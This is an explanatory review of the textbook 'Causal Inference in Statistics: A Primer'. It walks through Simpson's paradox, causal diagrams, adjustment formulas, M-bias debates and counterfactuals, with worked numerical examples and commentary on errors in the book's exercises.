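# "Causal Inference in Statistics: A Primer" by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016)

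## The book, its authors and the problem it starts from

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with questions of cause and effect, such as whether a drug cures people or how much schooling raises their pay. *Causal Inference in Statistics: A Primer* ("the Primer"), by Judea Pearl, Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell, is a 156-page introduction to the subject for students of elementary statistics. It grew out of a graduate course that Pearl had taught for some 20 years at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Wiley published it in March 2016. Pearl and colleagues want teachers to use it alongside an ordinary statistics textbook, partly to fill what they see as a gap in such books and partly because the Primer omits most of the theory of estimation. Readers learn which quantity answers a causal question, but not how precisely they can estimate it from a sample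 of a given size.

Pearl is a computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence and causal inference. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning. Glymour has a background in philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, and was a data analyst there and a science writer and editor for Pearl's laboratory. Jewell is a biostatistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies infectious disease and drug safety.

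The book has four chapters. Chapter 1 covers the probability and graph theory that a beginner needs and introduces the idea of a causal model. Chapter 2 explains how a causal model appears in data as a pattern of dependence and independence among variables. Chapter 3 is about predicting what an intervention would do, often from data in which nobody intervened. Chapter 4 covers counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened in a given case had something been different. The authors warn that this chapter is more advanced than the rest.

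Study questions follow nearly every section, and long sections also have some partway through, right after a new idea. They are numbered by section, so 1.2.3 is the third question of section 1.2. Many have several parts, and some include hints. In the preface the authors credit the solutions to Ang Li and Andrew Forney, but the title page of the solution manual by Pearl, Li and colleagues also lists Johannes Textor. In the first printing, Pearl and colleagues promised to put the solutions on the book's website. They now offer the public only a sample, and instructors must ask Wiley for the rest, so people who study alone do most of the exercises without an answer key.

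The text that UCLA hosts online differs slightly from the 2016 printing. Pearl and colleagues keep a list of corrections, last revised in July 2020, and a 2021 reprint of *Causal Inference in Statistics* also has revisions. Almost all the changes in Chapter 1 fix typos. The exception is a derivation of the slope of a regression line, where the first printing multiplied the equation by the wrong variable, so its final formula was correct but did not follow from the steps. No correction changes the numbers in the example below.

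### One set of numbers, two stories

Chapter 1 starts with a puzzle that readers can follow using only percentages. In it, 700 patients have access to a new drug, and 350 of them choose to take it.

| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 recovered (87%) |
| Women | 192 of 263 recovered (73%) | 55 of 80 recovered (69%) |
| Everyone | 273 of 350 recovered (78%) | 289 of 350 recovered (83%) |

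Men who took the drug did better than men who did not, and women who took it did better than women who did not, but drug takers as a whole did worse. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds in a whole population reverses in every subgroup. A doctor who took these results at face value would prescribe the drug to any patient whose sex she knew and withhold it from any patient whose sex she did not know, which is absurd.

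The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that each overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for men and women, and the weights can differ between the two columns. Here women make up 75% of the drug takers and only 23% of the others. So the 78% mostly reflects women, who recover less often with or without the drug, and the 83% mostly reflects men. The reversal also requires untreated men (87%) to recover more often than treated women (73%). If both treated groups had recovered more often than both untreated groups, the drug takers would have had the higher overall rate whatever the proportions of men and women.

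In Simpson's own medical example, from 1951, the treatment does better among men and among women, but overall recovery is 50% with or without it. This is not a reversal, although the book implies that it is. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, credits the first true reversal to Cohen and Nagel in 1934. The counts in the Primer's table come from elsewhere and exactly match a table in Wikipedia's *Simpson's paradox* that compares two treatments for kidney stones, with men in place of small stones and women in place of large stones.

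Should the doctor trust the separate rows or the bottom one? The authors answer by adding a fact that is not in the table. Suppose that oestrogen hinders recovery, so that women recover less often than men whatever they take. Women are also more likely to take the drug. Sex is then a common cause of treatment and outcome, and the usual name for such a variable is a confounder. A confounder makes treatment and outcome vary together even where the treatment does nothing. The remedy is to compare men with men and women with women, and on that comparison the drug helps. (Chapter 3 turns the separate comparisons into a single number for the whole population.)

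Next, the authors keep every count but swap the two column headings and replace sex with blood pressure, which the researchers measure at the end of the study.

| | No drug | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 recovered (87%) |
| High blood pressure | 192 of 263 recovered (73%) | 55 of 80 recovered (69%) |
| Everyone | 273 of 350 recovered (78%) | 289 of 350 recovered (83%) |

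In this story the drug lowers blood pressure, which helps recovery, but it is also toxic. Of the patients who took it, 77% ended with low pressure, against 25% of those who did not. Comparing only patients who ended with the same pressure leaves out this benefit and shows only the toxicity, which is why the drug looks worse in both upper rows. A patient deciding whether to take the drug needs to know its combined effect, which is in the bottom row: 83% recovered with the drug and 78% without it. The doctor should therefore recommend it.

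The use of two stories is older than the Primer. According to Pearl, Simpson had already noticed that the sensible reading sometimes comes from the combined table and sometimes from the separate ones, and Lindley and Novick made the point in 1981 with an example about plants, in which the third variable was the plant's height. Pearl also explains why the first story feels impossible and the second does not. He proves that an action which raises the chance of some event in every subgroup must raise it in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. The first story meets this condition because a drug does not change how many patients are women, but the second may not, since a drug can easily change how many have low blood pressure.

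So the data alone do not determine which table to use, and a larger sample would not help. Pearl points out that the structures behind these two stories are observationally equivalent, meaning that each can produce any distribution the other can. In bigger problems, data can rule out some causal stories, as Chapter 2 explains.

The verdicts also depend on the stories being accurate. In the first case, the separate rows give the right answer if sex is the only confounder. If richer patients also took the drug more often and recovered more often, splitting by sex would not be enough. Pearl and colleagues make the same point with an invented example in which students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades within each age group, and higher grades again within groups of the same age and family income. For the blood pressure verdict, they state in Chapter 3 that nothing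 that affects recovery may have influenced who took the drug.

### A notation for the story

The first piece of notation is P(A | B), the conditional probability of A given that B has occurred. Pearl and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a filter that keeps only the cases in which B is true, so that one can count how many of them also have A. In the first table, P(recovery | drug) is 273/350, or 0.78, and P(recovery | drug, man) is 81/87, or 0.93. Filtering selects patients without changing their treatment, so P(recovery | drug) describes people who chose the drug. The doctor needs to know what would happen if she gave it to people, and the difficulty is working that out from data on those who chose it.

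Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use the Monty Hall problem to show that even plain probability can depend on how the data came about. A contestant picks door A from three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is and must not reveal it, opens door C and shows a goat. If the car is behind A, the host could have opened B or C, so he opens C half the time; if it is behind B, he has to open C. Door B is therefore twice as likely as door A to hide the car, and the contestant should switch. If the host had instead tossed a coin to choose between B and C and happened to reveal the same goat, doors A and B would be equally likely to hide the car.

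To write down how data come about, the book uses a structural causal model. It has two sets of variables and a set of functions. The exogenous variables are the ones whose causes the modeller does not try to explain. The endogenous variables are the ones the model does explain, and each has a function that sets its value from the values of other variables in the model. One variable is a direct cause of another if it appears in that other variable's function. In the book's first example X is a person's years of schooling, Y is years in the profession, and Z is salary:

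Z = 2X + 3Y

Here X and Y are exogenous and Z is endogenous. Someone with 16 years of schooling and 5 in the profession earns 2 × 16 + 3 × 5 = 47, in the salary's units, and one more year of schooling would have made it 49. The equation describes causation in one direction only. Algebra permits the rearrangement X = (Z − 3Y)/2, but a pay rise does not add to anyone's years at school. The definition of a cause also depends heavily on prior assumptions, since whoever writes this equation has already assumed that schooling affects pay.

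A causal diagram shows which variables in a model directly affect which others, but not by how much. Each variable has an arrow into it from every variable in its function, so the diagram for the salary model is X → Z ← Y. The Primer deals mainly with directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), which are diagrams where no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Leaving out the coefficients is useful because people usually know the direction of an influence but not its size. Most would agree that sex affects height and that height affects performance at basketball, but few would put a figure on either effect. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. The salary diagram has no arrow between X and Y, which implies that schooling has no effect on years in the profession. This is doubtful, since people who study longer start work later.

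A diagram also makes probabilities easier to handle. A full probability table for ten two-valued variables has 1,024 rows, but with an acyclic diagram the joint probability is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. The book's example is a chain from clouds to rain to wet pavement to slippery pavement. Most people would struggle to guess the probability of clouds, no rain, dry pavement and slippery pavement together. It is easier to guess the probability of clouds (0.5), no rain given clouds (0.75), dry pavement given no rain (0.9) and slippery pavement given dry pavement (0.05), and multiply them to get about 0.017.

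The two drug stories differ in the direction of one arrow, which runs from sex to drug taking in the first and from drug taking to blood pressure in the second. A confounder is a variable with arrows leading to both treatment and outcome. A randomised experiment removes the arrow into treatment, because chance alone decides who receives it. Men and women would then take the drug at about the same rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that with no link between sex and treatment, splitting by sex cannot produce a reversal. The patients in the Primer's table chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Randomising is often impossible, and Pearl and colleagues give the example of wildfires, where researchers cannot control the weather.

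### The first exercises

In the questions after Simpson's paradox, beginners have to think of causal explanations before they have any formulas to apply. In Question 1.2.1, they explain what is wrong with some everyday inferences. One is that marrying will raise your earnings because income and marriage are correlated. But higher earnings may make people more likely to marry, or age may raise both. Another is that a town should cut its fire brigade because more firefighters turn up when there are more fires. Here, the fires clearly cause the firefighters to turn up. In the next question, readers construct a table of batting averages that shows a reversal.

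In Question 1.2.3, the reader must decide whether to use combined or separate data. In part (a), doctors tend to give treatment A for large kidney stones, which are more severe, and treatment B for small ones. A patient who does not know the size of her stone should still use the figures for each size, because size affects both the choice of treatment and the chance of success. If A does better on both small and large stones, as it does in the real figures, she should choose A. In part (b), one surgeon does mostly easy operations and the other mostly difficult ones, and a patient should again use the separate figures. If each surgeon were better at one kind, she would have to weight their success rates by how common each kind is.

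Question 1.2.4 is meant to keep students from concluding from this that they should split the data by anything that precedes the treatment. The day before a randomised drug trial, a nurse gives lollipops to some patients who seem depressed, most of them in the ward that will get the drug. The drug then proves beneficial overall, although drug takers do worse both among patients with lollipops and among those without. Because the drug was assigned at random, one should trust the combined figures, even though the lollipops came first.

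However, the question contains a mistake that remains in the corrected text. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's conditions for a reversal, the drug group can do worse in both subgroups and better overall only if lollipops are associated with recovery as well as with the drug. In the hint, lollipops are associated with depression, and depression with a lower chance of recovery. A reversal could then only run the other way, with the drug group doing better in each subgroup and worse overall. The right answer about which table to trust stays the same, but a student cannot construct numbers that fit the story as printed.

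## Causal diagrams and the effects of interventions

Chapters 2 and 3 of the Primer teach a procedure that replaces case-by-case judgement about stories like those of the two drugs. The reader works out which variables are dependent according to a diagram, changes the diagram to represent an intervention, and looks for a formula that predicts the intervention's result from observational data.

### How dependence travels through a diagram

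Paths in a diagram are built from three patterns. In a chain, such as school funding → test scores → college acceptance, the first variable affects the last through the middle one. In a fork, one variable causes two others, as when hot weather raises both ice cream sales and violent crime. In both patterns the outer variables usually vary together, and holding the middle one fixed makes them independent. Among days with the same temperature, knowing the ice cream sales does not help predict crime.

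Conditioning on a collider, a variable where two arrows meet, can instead make independent variables dependent. Pearl and colleagues give the example of two independent fair coins and a bell that rings if at least one lands on heads. If the bell rings, three equally likely cases remain, and coin 1 is heads in two of them, so its chance of being heads is 2/3. If a listener then learns that coin 2 is heads, only two cases remain and the chance falls to 1/2. If coin 2 is tails, coin 1 must be heads. Knowing that the bell rang therefore makes the coins dependent, although neither affects the other. The Monty Hall problem has the same structure, because the host's choice of door depends on both the contestant's choice and the position of the car.

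Conditioning on an effect of a collider also makes the collider's causes dependent, but more weakly. Suppose the listener relies on a witness who always reports a ring when there is one and reports a false ring half the time when there isn't. After a report, the chance that coin 1 is heads is 57%, and it falls to 50% if the listener learns that coin 2 is heads.

Most diagrams have several paths between two variables, and the rule called d-separation covers them all. A path can run along arrows in either direction. Holding a set of variables fixed blocks a path if the path contains either of these:

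- a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set
- a collider that is outside the set and has no descendants (variables that it affects, directly or indirectly) in the set

If a set of variables blocks every path between two others, those two must be independent conditional on that set, assuming that the unexplained causes of different variables are independent of each other. Variables connected by an open path are usually dependent, but not always. Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, give an example in which the sum and the difference of two variables are independent, even though they share both causes, because the two influences cancel.

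Data can refute a diagram by contradicting these predictions. If funding still predicts acceptance among schools with the same test scores, the chain above is wrong because it omits another path between funding and acceptance. But such data cannot distinguish the chain from its reverse, or from a fork in which test scores cause both other variables, because all three diagrams predict the same single independence. In general, two diagrams predict the same independences if they have arrows between the same pairs of variables, regardless of direction, and the same colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Both drug diagrams have an arrow between every pair of variables, so they predict no independence that data could contradict.

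### From seeing to doing

P(Y = y | X = x) describes the people whose X happens to be x, while P(Y = y | do(X = x)) describes the population as it would be if someone set X to x for everyone. On the diagram, this intervention removes every arrow into X, because X no longer responds to its usual causes, and leaves all the other arrows in place. For example, if temperature affects both ice cream sales and crime, closing every ice cream shop removes the arrow from temperature to sales. No path then connects sales with crime, so the closure would not prevent any crime. The method assumes that the intervention has no side effects. This assumption might fail if, for example, a drug works differently on patients who are forced to take it against their religious beliefs.

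In the first drug story, let X be the drug, Y recovery and Z sex. Removing the arrow from sex to the drug gives a modified model, whose probabilities the book writes as Pm. Splitting the population by sex gives

P(y | do(x)) = Pm(y | x) = Σz Pm(y | x, z) Pm(z | x)

where Σz means adding up over the values of Z. In the modified model sex and the drug are independent, so Pm(z | x) is simply Pm(z). The intervention does not change how many patients are women, nor how recovery responds to the drug in each sex, so the original probabilities can replace the modified ones:

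P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

This is the adjustment formula. The ordinary P(y | x) averages the same recovery rates but weights them by P(z | x), the mix of men and women among those who chose x.

Of the 700 patients, 51% are men and 49% are women. Using rounded percentages, Pearl and colleagues calculate that 0.832 of patients would recover if everyone took the drug and 0.782 if nobody did, an average causal effect of 0.050. The exact fractions give about 0.054. The raw difference between takers and non-takers was −0.046, so adjusting for sex changes the sign. In the blood pressure story, no arrow enters the drug, so intervening removes no arrows and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x). The effect is therefore the raw difference, +0.046. The same reasoning proves that a randomised experiment gives the causal effect without adjustment.

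### Choosing what to adjust for

The derivation adjusts for the direct causes of treatment, but researchers often cannot measure them all. The backdoor criterion identifies other variables that can be adjusted for instead. Adjusting for a set of variables is sufficient to estimate the effect of X on Y if the set contains no descendant of X and blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. In one of the book's examples, social class affects both a patient's weight and the decision to take a drug, and weight affects recovery. The study did not record class, but adjusting for weight is enough because it blocks the only backdoor path, drug ← class → weight → recovery.

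When people are grouped by dozens of variables, most groups contain too few people to compare. Inverse probability weighting avoids grouping by weighting each person by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received, given their other characteristics. About 24% of the men took the drug, so each man who took it counts as 4.1 people, while each woman who took it counts as 1.3. The weighted recovery rate is again 0.83. Like ordinary adjustment, the method needs variables that satisfy the backdoor criterion.

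Many researchers adjust by regression instead, and Pearl, Glymour and Jewell warn them not to confuse regression coefficients with structural coefficients. A regression coefficient is a slope of the line that best fits the data, while a structural coefficient is the amount Y would change if someone raised X by one unit and held Y's other direct causes fixed. In *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023) built a teaching data set from the equation Y = 0.5X + Z plus noise, in which Z also affects X. Regressing Y on X alone gives a coefficient of 1, twice the true effect. Adding Z to the regression gives 0.5, because Z satisfies the backdoor criterion.

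### The front-door formula

Sometimes no measured variable can block a backdoor path. Before 1970, the tobacco industry suggested that a gene might cause both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine, and researchers could not adjust for an unknown gene. Pearl and colleagues show that researchers may still be able to compute the effect of smoking if they measure something that lies between smoking and cancer, such as tar in the lungs. Their example uses invented, deliberately absurd data, and the table shows how many people have cancer, in thousands.

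| | Smokers | Nonsmokers |
|---|---|---|
| Tar | 57 of 380 (15%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| No tar | 2 of 20 (10%) | 342 of 380 (90%) |
| Everyone | 59 of 400 (14.75%) | 361 of 400 (90.25%) |

Smoking looks like excellent protection. But the assumed diagram is smoking → tar → cancer, with the gene affecting smoking and cancer, and it allows the effect to be calculated in two stages. No open backdoor path connects smoking with tar, so smoking raises the chance of tar from 5% to 95%. The backdoor path from tar to cancer runs through smoking, so the next stage adjusts for smoking. Half the people smoke, which gives a cancer rate of (15% + 95%)/2 = 55% if everyone had tar and (10% + 90%)/2 = 50% if nobody did. Putting the stages together:

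- do(smoke): 0.95 × 55% + 0.05 × 50% = 54.75%
- do(not smoke): 0.05 × 55% + 0.95 × 50% = 50.25%

Smoking therefore raises the risk by 4.5 percentage points. In symbols, with x′ running over both smoking and not smoking, the front-door formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(z | x) Σx′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

The result assumes that smoking affects cancer only through tar, that smoking and tar have no unmeasured common cause, and that smoking blocks every backdoor path between tar and cancer. The last assumption would fail if, for example, some factory jobs both left tar in the lungs and caused cancer in another way. The data must also include people with and without tar among both smokers and nonsmokers, as they do here. The table cannot confirm any of the three assumptions about the diagram.

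Few real problems fit these conditions. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) describes real applications as limited, but some recent ones in epidemiology as promising. One of these, from 2023, estimated how much mobile stroke units (ambulances equipped to treat strokes) improve patients' condition three months later. The variable in the middle was the time from dispatch to clot-dissolving treatment. The formula gives the whole effect only if the units help solely by making that treatment faster, but their crews might also help in other ways.

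*Toward a Semiparametric Efficiency Theory under Equality Constraints in Nested Markov Models* (2026) applies an extended front-door model to smoking and heart disease, using data from the long-running Framingham study. All its estimators suggest that smoking slightly shortens the time until heart disease or the end of a person's record, but their agreement is weak evidence for the diagram because they all rely on it. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) proves that the front-door formula also holds for some diagrams that don't meet Pearl's original conditions. Researchers can therefore use the formula with more diagrams, but they still have to find a real case in which they can defend one.

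### Lollipops, seat belts and adjusting for everything

Many statisticians advise researchers to adjust for every variable measured before treatment. The lollipop question shows how this can go wrong. Question 3.3.3 returns to the nurse who, before a randomised trial, gave lollipops mostly to depressed patients in the drug ward. It asks for a diagram and the variables that need adjustment. The path between drug and recovery is:

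drug ← ward → lollipop ← depression → recovery

Receiving a lollipop is a collider, so it already blocks the path. The correct analysis adjusts for no variables, because adjusting for lollipops would open the path.

The book gives no figures, but a simple example shows the problem. Suppose that each ward has 200 patients, half of them depressed, and that the drug has no effect. The recovery rate is 40% among depressed patients and 80% among the others. The nurse gives lollipops to 80 depressed patients in the drug ward and 20 in the placebo ward.

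| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Lollipop | 32 of 80 recovered (40%) | 8 of 20 recovered (40%) |
| No lollipop | 88 of 120 recovered (73%) | 112 of 180 recovered (62%) |
| Everyone | 120 of 200 recovered (60%) | 120 of 200 recovered (60%) |

The bottom row correctly shows no effect. Among patients without lollipops, however, the placebo group includes many more depressed people, whom the nurse missed. Because a quarter of all patients got a lollipop, the adjustment formula gives recovery rates of 65% with the drug and 57% without it, so a useless drug appears to work. Adjusting for depression as well would remove the error, but nobody recorded which patients were depressed. In the last part of the question, the nurse hands out the lollipops after the study, still favouring treated patients. The lollipop is then a descendant of the drug, so the backdoor criterion rules out adjusting for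 it.

This error is called M-bias after the shape of its diagram, and Pearl and the statistician Donald Rubin had a long dispute about it. Rubin helped develop the potential outcomes framework, which defines effects by comparing each unit's outcomes under different treatments. In 2007 he published a paper on designing observational studies with propensity scores, the estimated probabilities of treatment that are also used in inverse probability weighting. The researcher Ian Shrier asked in a letter whether such methods could increase bias. Pearl (2008), in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, complained that Rubin's reply had not answered the question, and said that they could. A propensity score balances only the variables that go into it, and choosing those variables requires causal knowledge. Pearl then took the argument to Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, where *Resolving disputes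 between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference* (2009) lists the questions he wanted readers to discuss, including whether M-bias is just a mathematical curiosity. Rubin thought it very rare, and compared it to balancing a cone on its point.

Pearl's example is a study of smoking and lung cancer that adjusts for seat-belt use. Attitudes to social norms might affect both seat-belt use and smoking, while attitudes to health might affect both seat-belt use and cancer. If the two attitudes are independent, seat-belt use is a collider and adjusting for it creates bias.

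Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated this bias for linear models in which the treatment has no effect and every variable has a standard deviation of 1. If a, b, c and d are the strengths of the four arrows in the M, with a and b on the treatment side, adjustment produces a bias of −abcd/(1 − (ab)²). The product of four fractions is small, so the bias is only −0.0016 when all four strengths are 0.2 and −0.0082 when they are 0.3. It grows to −1/3 when they are about 0.71, which is near the limit of what the model allows.

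Ding and Miratrix then relaxed the diagram's assumptions. If the two hidden causes are correlated, not adjusting for the collider also produces bias. When that correlation and the strength of each arrow are 0.2, the adjusted estimate has 71% as much bias as the unadjusted one. If the collider also directly affects treatment and outcome, it is a confounder too, and adjustment reduces the bias further, from 0.056 to −0.0017, again with every strength at 0.2. When all the strengths are equal, adjustment gives the smaller bias across about 75% of their possible values. Ding and Miratrix doubt that the two attitudes in the seat-belt example are independent, since income and family background probably affect both. They conclude that adjusting for all pre-treatment variables is reasonable in linear systems except in extreme cases.

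In *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, Pearl (2015) accepted their analysis but not their conclusion, and argued that indiscriminate adjustment is likely to add appreciable bias. In *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, Thoemmes (2015) examined a wider range of values. Like Pearl, he found combinations in which adjusting and not adjusting do equal harm, but he also confirmed some of Ding and Miratrix's results. A percentage of possible values is a poor guide to practice because it treats every combination of strengths as equally likely.

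Larger errors are easy to construct. In a data set by D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues, adjusting for a pre-treatment collider gives an estimate of 0.88 when the true effect is 1, though one of the arrows has to be eight times as strong as the others. Gorbach and colleagues use yes-or-no variables and a collider that depends on whether its two causes differ, and adjusting for it reduces the estimated effect from 0.16 to 0.06. (They print both figures with a minus sign, but the probabilities they list make them positive.) So Pearl is right that no general rule makes adjustment safe, but Rubin's side has the stronger case that it rarely does serious harm. A researcher who doubts whether a variable is a confounder or a pure collider will usually do less harm by including it than by leaving it out.

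Leaving the variable out of the analysis may not be enough, because selecting study participants based on it can have the same effect as adjusting for it. Gorbach and colleagues describe research on preterm birth and childhood diabetes that included only mothers without diabetes. A mother's diabetes may depend on her social circumstances, which also affect preterm birth, and on her genes, which also affect the child's risk of diabetes.

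### Can anyone draw the right diagram?

All these methods start from a diagram, and critics doubt that researchers can draw one accurately. Geraldo Bastías (2024) reports in *Credible Causal Inference Beyond Toy Models* that many social scientists think it impossible to model everything that produces a treatment and an outcome. They prefer to look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who gets the treatment, so that they need to understand only that process. Gorbach and colleagues add that the potential outcomes approach may need fewer assumptions. It requires that the measured variables account for all confounding, but researchers don't have to specify fully how those variables affect one another. Acyclic diagrams also exclude feedback loops, which are common in cell biology, although researchers can often solve this by giving a variable a separate node for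 each point in time.

Geraldo Bastías replies that researchers who avoid diagrams still make assumptions, and that real studies seldom match the standard templates their authors cite. A diagram states assumptions researchers were already willing to make, in a form others can criticise. This is a good answer to people who adjust for a list of variables and assert that no confounding remains. It is a weaker answer to people who use a well-run natural experiment, where knowing how people came to be treated can replace much of the diagram.

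The assumptions in a causal diagram can be false. Geraldo Bastías recommends testing the independences that a diagram implies and calculating how much the answer would change if its untestable assumptions were somewhat wrong. For smoking and lung cancer, researchers have calculated how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain the whole association. Pearl and colleagues mention this work in a parenthesis but don't show how to do the calculation.

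## Counterfactual questions about individual cases

Chapter 3 gives formulas for predicting how an intervention would affect a population. Chapter 4 covers counterfactual questions about events that have already happened. For example, a driver at a fork takes Sepulveda Boulevard instead of the freeway and gets home after an hour in heavy traffic. The question is whether the freeway would have been quicker.

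The do-operator cannot express this counterfactual question. E(driving time | do(freeway), driving time = 1 hour), where E means the expected, or average, value, is the average duration of freeway trips that take an hour, which is an hour. Removing the condition "driving time = 1 hour" gives a quantity that an experiment could estimate, but ignores what the driver has learned. An hour on Sepulveda suggests unusual traffic, perhaps because of a brush fire, which may have slowed the freeway too.

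Pearl and colleagues therefore use separate symbols for the two driving times, Y₁ for the freeway and Y₀ for Sepulveda. If X is 1 when the driver takes the freeway and 0 when the driver takes Sepulveda, the quantity to estimate is E(Y₁ | X = 0, Y = 1), the expected freeway time given that the driver took Sepulveda and the drive took an hour.

A structural causal model gives these symbols an exact meaning. If u stands for all the background factors in one particular case, then Yx(u) is the value that Y takes in that case when X = x replaces the model's equation for X, while the other equations and the background factors stay the same. The consistency rule follows from this definition. If X actually equals x, then Yx equals the observed Y, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. The driver's Y₀ is therefore one hour, and we need a model only to find Y₁.

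### Joe's exam score

The book's worked example is about a student called Joe. X is time spent in an after-school programme, H is homework and Y is an exam score, all in standard deviations above the average. The equations are:

H = 0.5X + U_H

Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y

U_H and U_Y represent everything else that affects homework and scores. Joe has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. To find what he would have scored with twice the homework, the reader takes three steps, which the book calls abduction, action and prediction:

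1. Infer Joe's background factors from the evidence. U_H = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and U_Y = 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75.
2. Change the model by replacing the equation for H with H = 2.
3. Compute the outcome. Y = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90.

("Twice" is loose here. Going from one standard deviation above the average to two does not double Joe's hours unless the average student does no homework.)

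The answer is a single number only because the model assumes that the coefficients are the same for every student, that each equation has one additive background term, and that Joe's background terms would not change if he did more homework. In such a model an extra unit of homework adds 0.4 to anyone's score, so adding 0.4 to Joe's 1.5 gives the same answer as the three steps. If homework helped some students more than others, Joe's data would fit many different answers. The three steps would then give a probability for each possible set of background factors, and an average score weighted by those probabilities.

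### People who choose the treatment

Suppose a government tests a job training programme in a randomised pilot and finds that it helps people get hired. The government then opens the programme to any unemployed person who wants to enrol, and an even higher proportion of graduates find jobs. Critics say that the volunteers are more resourceful and better connected, and would have found work anyway. The pilot cannot directly test this claim, because it measured the effect on people picked at random.

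What matters here is the effect of treatment on the treated, E(Y₁ − Y₀ | X = 1). By the consistency rule, the average of Y₁ among enrollees is just their actual hiring rate. The average of Y₀ is the rate they would have had without training. If a set of variables Z satisfies the backdoor criterion, this is

E(Y₀ | X = 1) = Σz E(Y | X = 0, Z = z) P(z | X = 1)

It is the adjustment formula again, but with weights from the people who chose treatment instead of the whole population.

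Study question 4.4.1 applies this to the first drug story, in which sex is the only confounder. The 350 drug takers were 87 men and 263 women. Among patients who did not take the drug, 87% of men and 69% of women recovered, so about 73.2% of the takers would have recovered without it, compared with the 78% who did recover with it. The drug therefore raised the takers' recovery rate by 4.8 percentage points. This is less than the 5.4 points for the whole population because most takers were women and the drug helps women less.

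The sample solution to the question also gives a method that doesn't require Z. The average of Y₀ over everyone, which an experiment can measure, combines the rate among people who declined treatment with the unknown rate among people who chose it, so one can solve for the unknown rate. The government could do this with its own figures if the pilot drew on the same population as the full programme.

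In question 4.4.2, a different Joe has just bought his first cigarettes and wonders whether to start smoking. In the invented tar data, smoking raises the population's cancer rate by 4.5 percentage points. Joe's decision to smoke is evidence that his own risk is low, because people who decide to smoke rarely get cancer in these data. Their rate is 14.75% with smoking and would be 10.25% without it, so smoking raises their risk by the same 4.5 points.

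### Direct and indirect effects

Gender can affect hiring directly, through discrimination, and indirectly, through qualifications. The traditional way to isolate the direct effect is to compare equally qualified men and women. This can mislead if family income affects both qualifications and hiring, because qualifications are then a collider:

gender → qualifications ← income → hiring

Suppose women need more family money than men do to get the same degree. Women with that degree will then tend to come from richer families, whose connections help them get jobs, so comparing them with men who have the same degree will hide some of the discrimination. Pearl and colleagues instead imagine an intervention that sets everyone's qualifications to the same level. The remaining difference in hiring between men and women is the controlled direct effect. If income is the only confounder, researchers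 can estimate this effect by comparing men and women with the same qualifications and income, then averaging the differences over the population's incomes.

That effect may differ at each level of qualification, and a policymaker cannot tell from it whether to fight prejudice or reform education. Each policy would disable one path and leave the other working. Describing the result of gender-blind hiring requires a counterfactual, the rate at which employers would hire women if the women kept their current qualifications but were treated as men. Question 4.5.4 gives figures for this example.

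| | Highly qualified | Hired if highly qualified | Hired if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 75% | 80% | 40% |
| Women | 40% | 30% | 20% |

Employers hire 70% of the men and 24% of the women, a gap of 46 points. If they hired women at the same rates as equally qualified men, they would hire 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56% of them. This gain of 32 points, 70% of the gap, is the natural direct effect. If women instead had the men's qualifications but still faced the present prejudice, employers would hire 27.5% of them. This gain of 3.5 points is the natural indirect effect.

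The two gains do not add up to 46 because a high qualification raises a man's chance by 40 points and a woman's by 10. Once hiring was gender-blind, equalising qualifications would close the remaining 14 points, so educational reform would have four times the effect after the prejudice had gone. (Confusingly, the formula in section 4.4.5 gives the natural indirect effect as minus 14 points, because it starts from men instead of women.) All of these figures assume no confounding, so they would be wrong if family income mattered as described above.

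### Was the drug to blame?

Courts often ask whether harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's action. Pearl and colleagues express this as the probability of necessity, PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1), which is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. A plaintiff has to show that this probability is above one half.

In the book's invented case, Mr A chose to take a drug for back pain and died. The manufacturer cites an experiment in which the drug hardly changed the death rate. The plaintiff replies that the people in the experiment, unlike Mr A, did not choose whether to take the drug, and produces a survey of patients who did.

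| | Experiment, drug | Experiment, no drug | Survey, drug | Survey, no drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

The survey seems to help the manufacturer, since far fewer drug users died. Combined with the experiment, it does the reverse. Let x be taking the drug, y death, and x′ and y′ their opposites. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived these bounds:

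[P(y) − P(y | do(x′))] / P(x, y) ≤ PN ≤ [P(y′ | do(x′)) − P(x′, y′)] / P(x, y)

The lower bound is 0 if the left side is negative, and the upper bound is 1 if the right side exceeds 1. Here the lower bound is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1, so the drug certainly killed Mr A.

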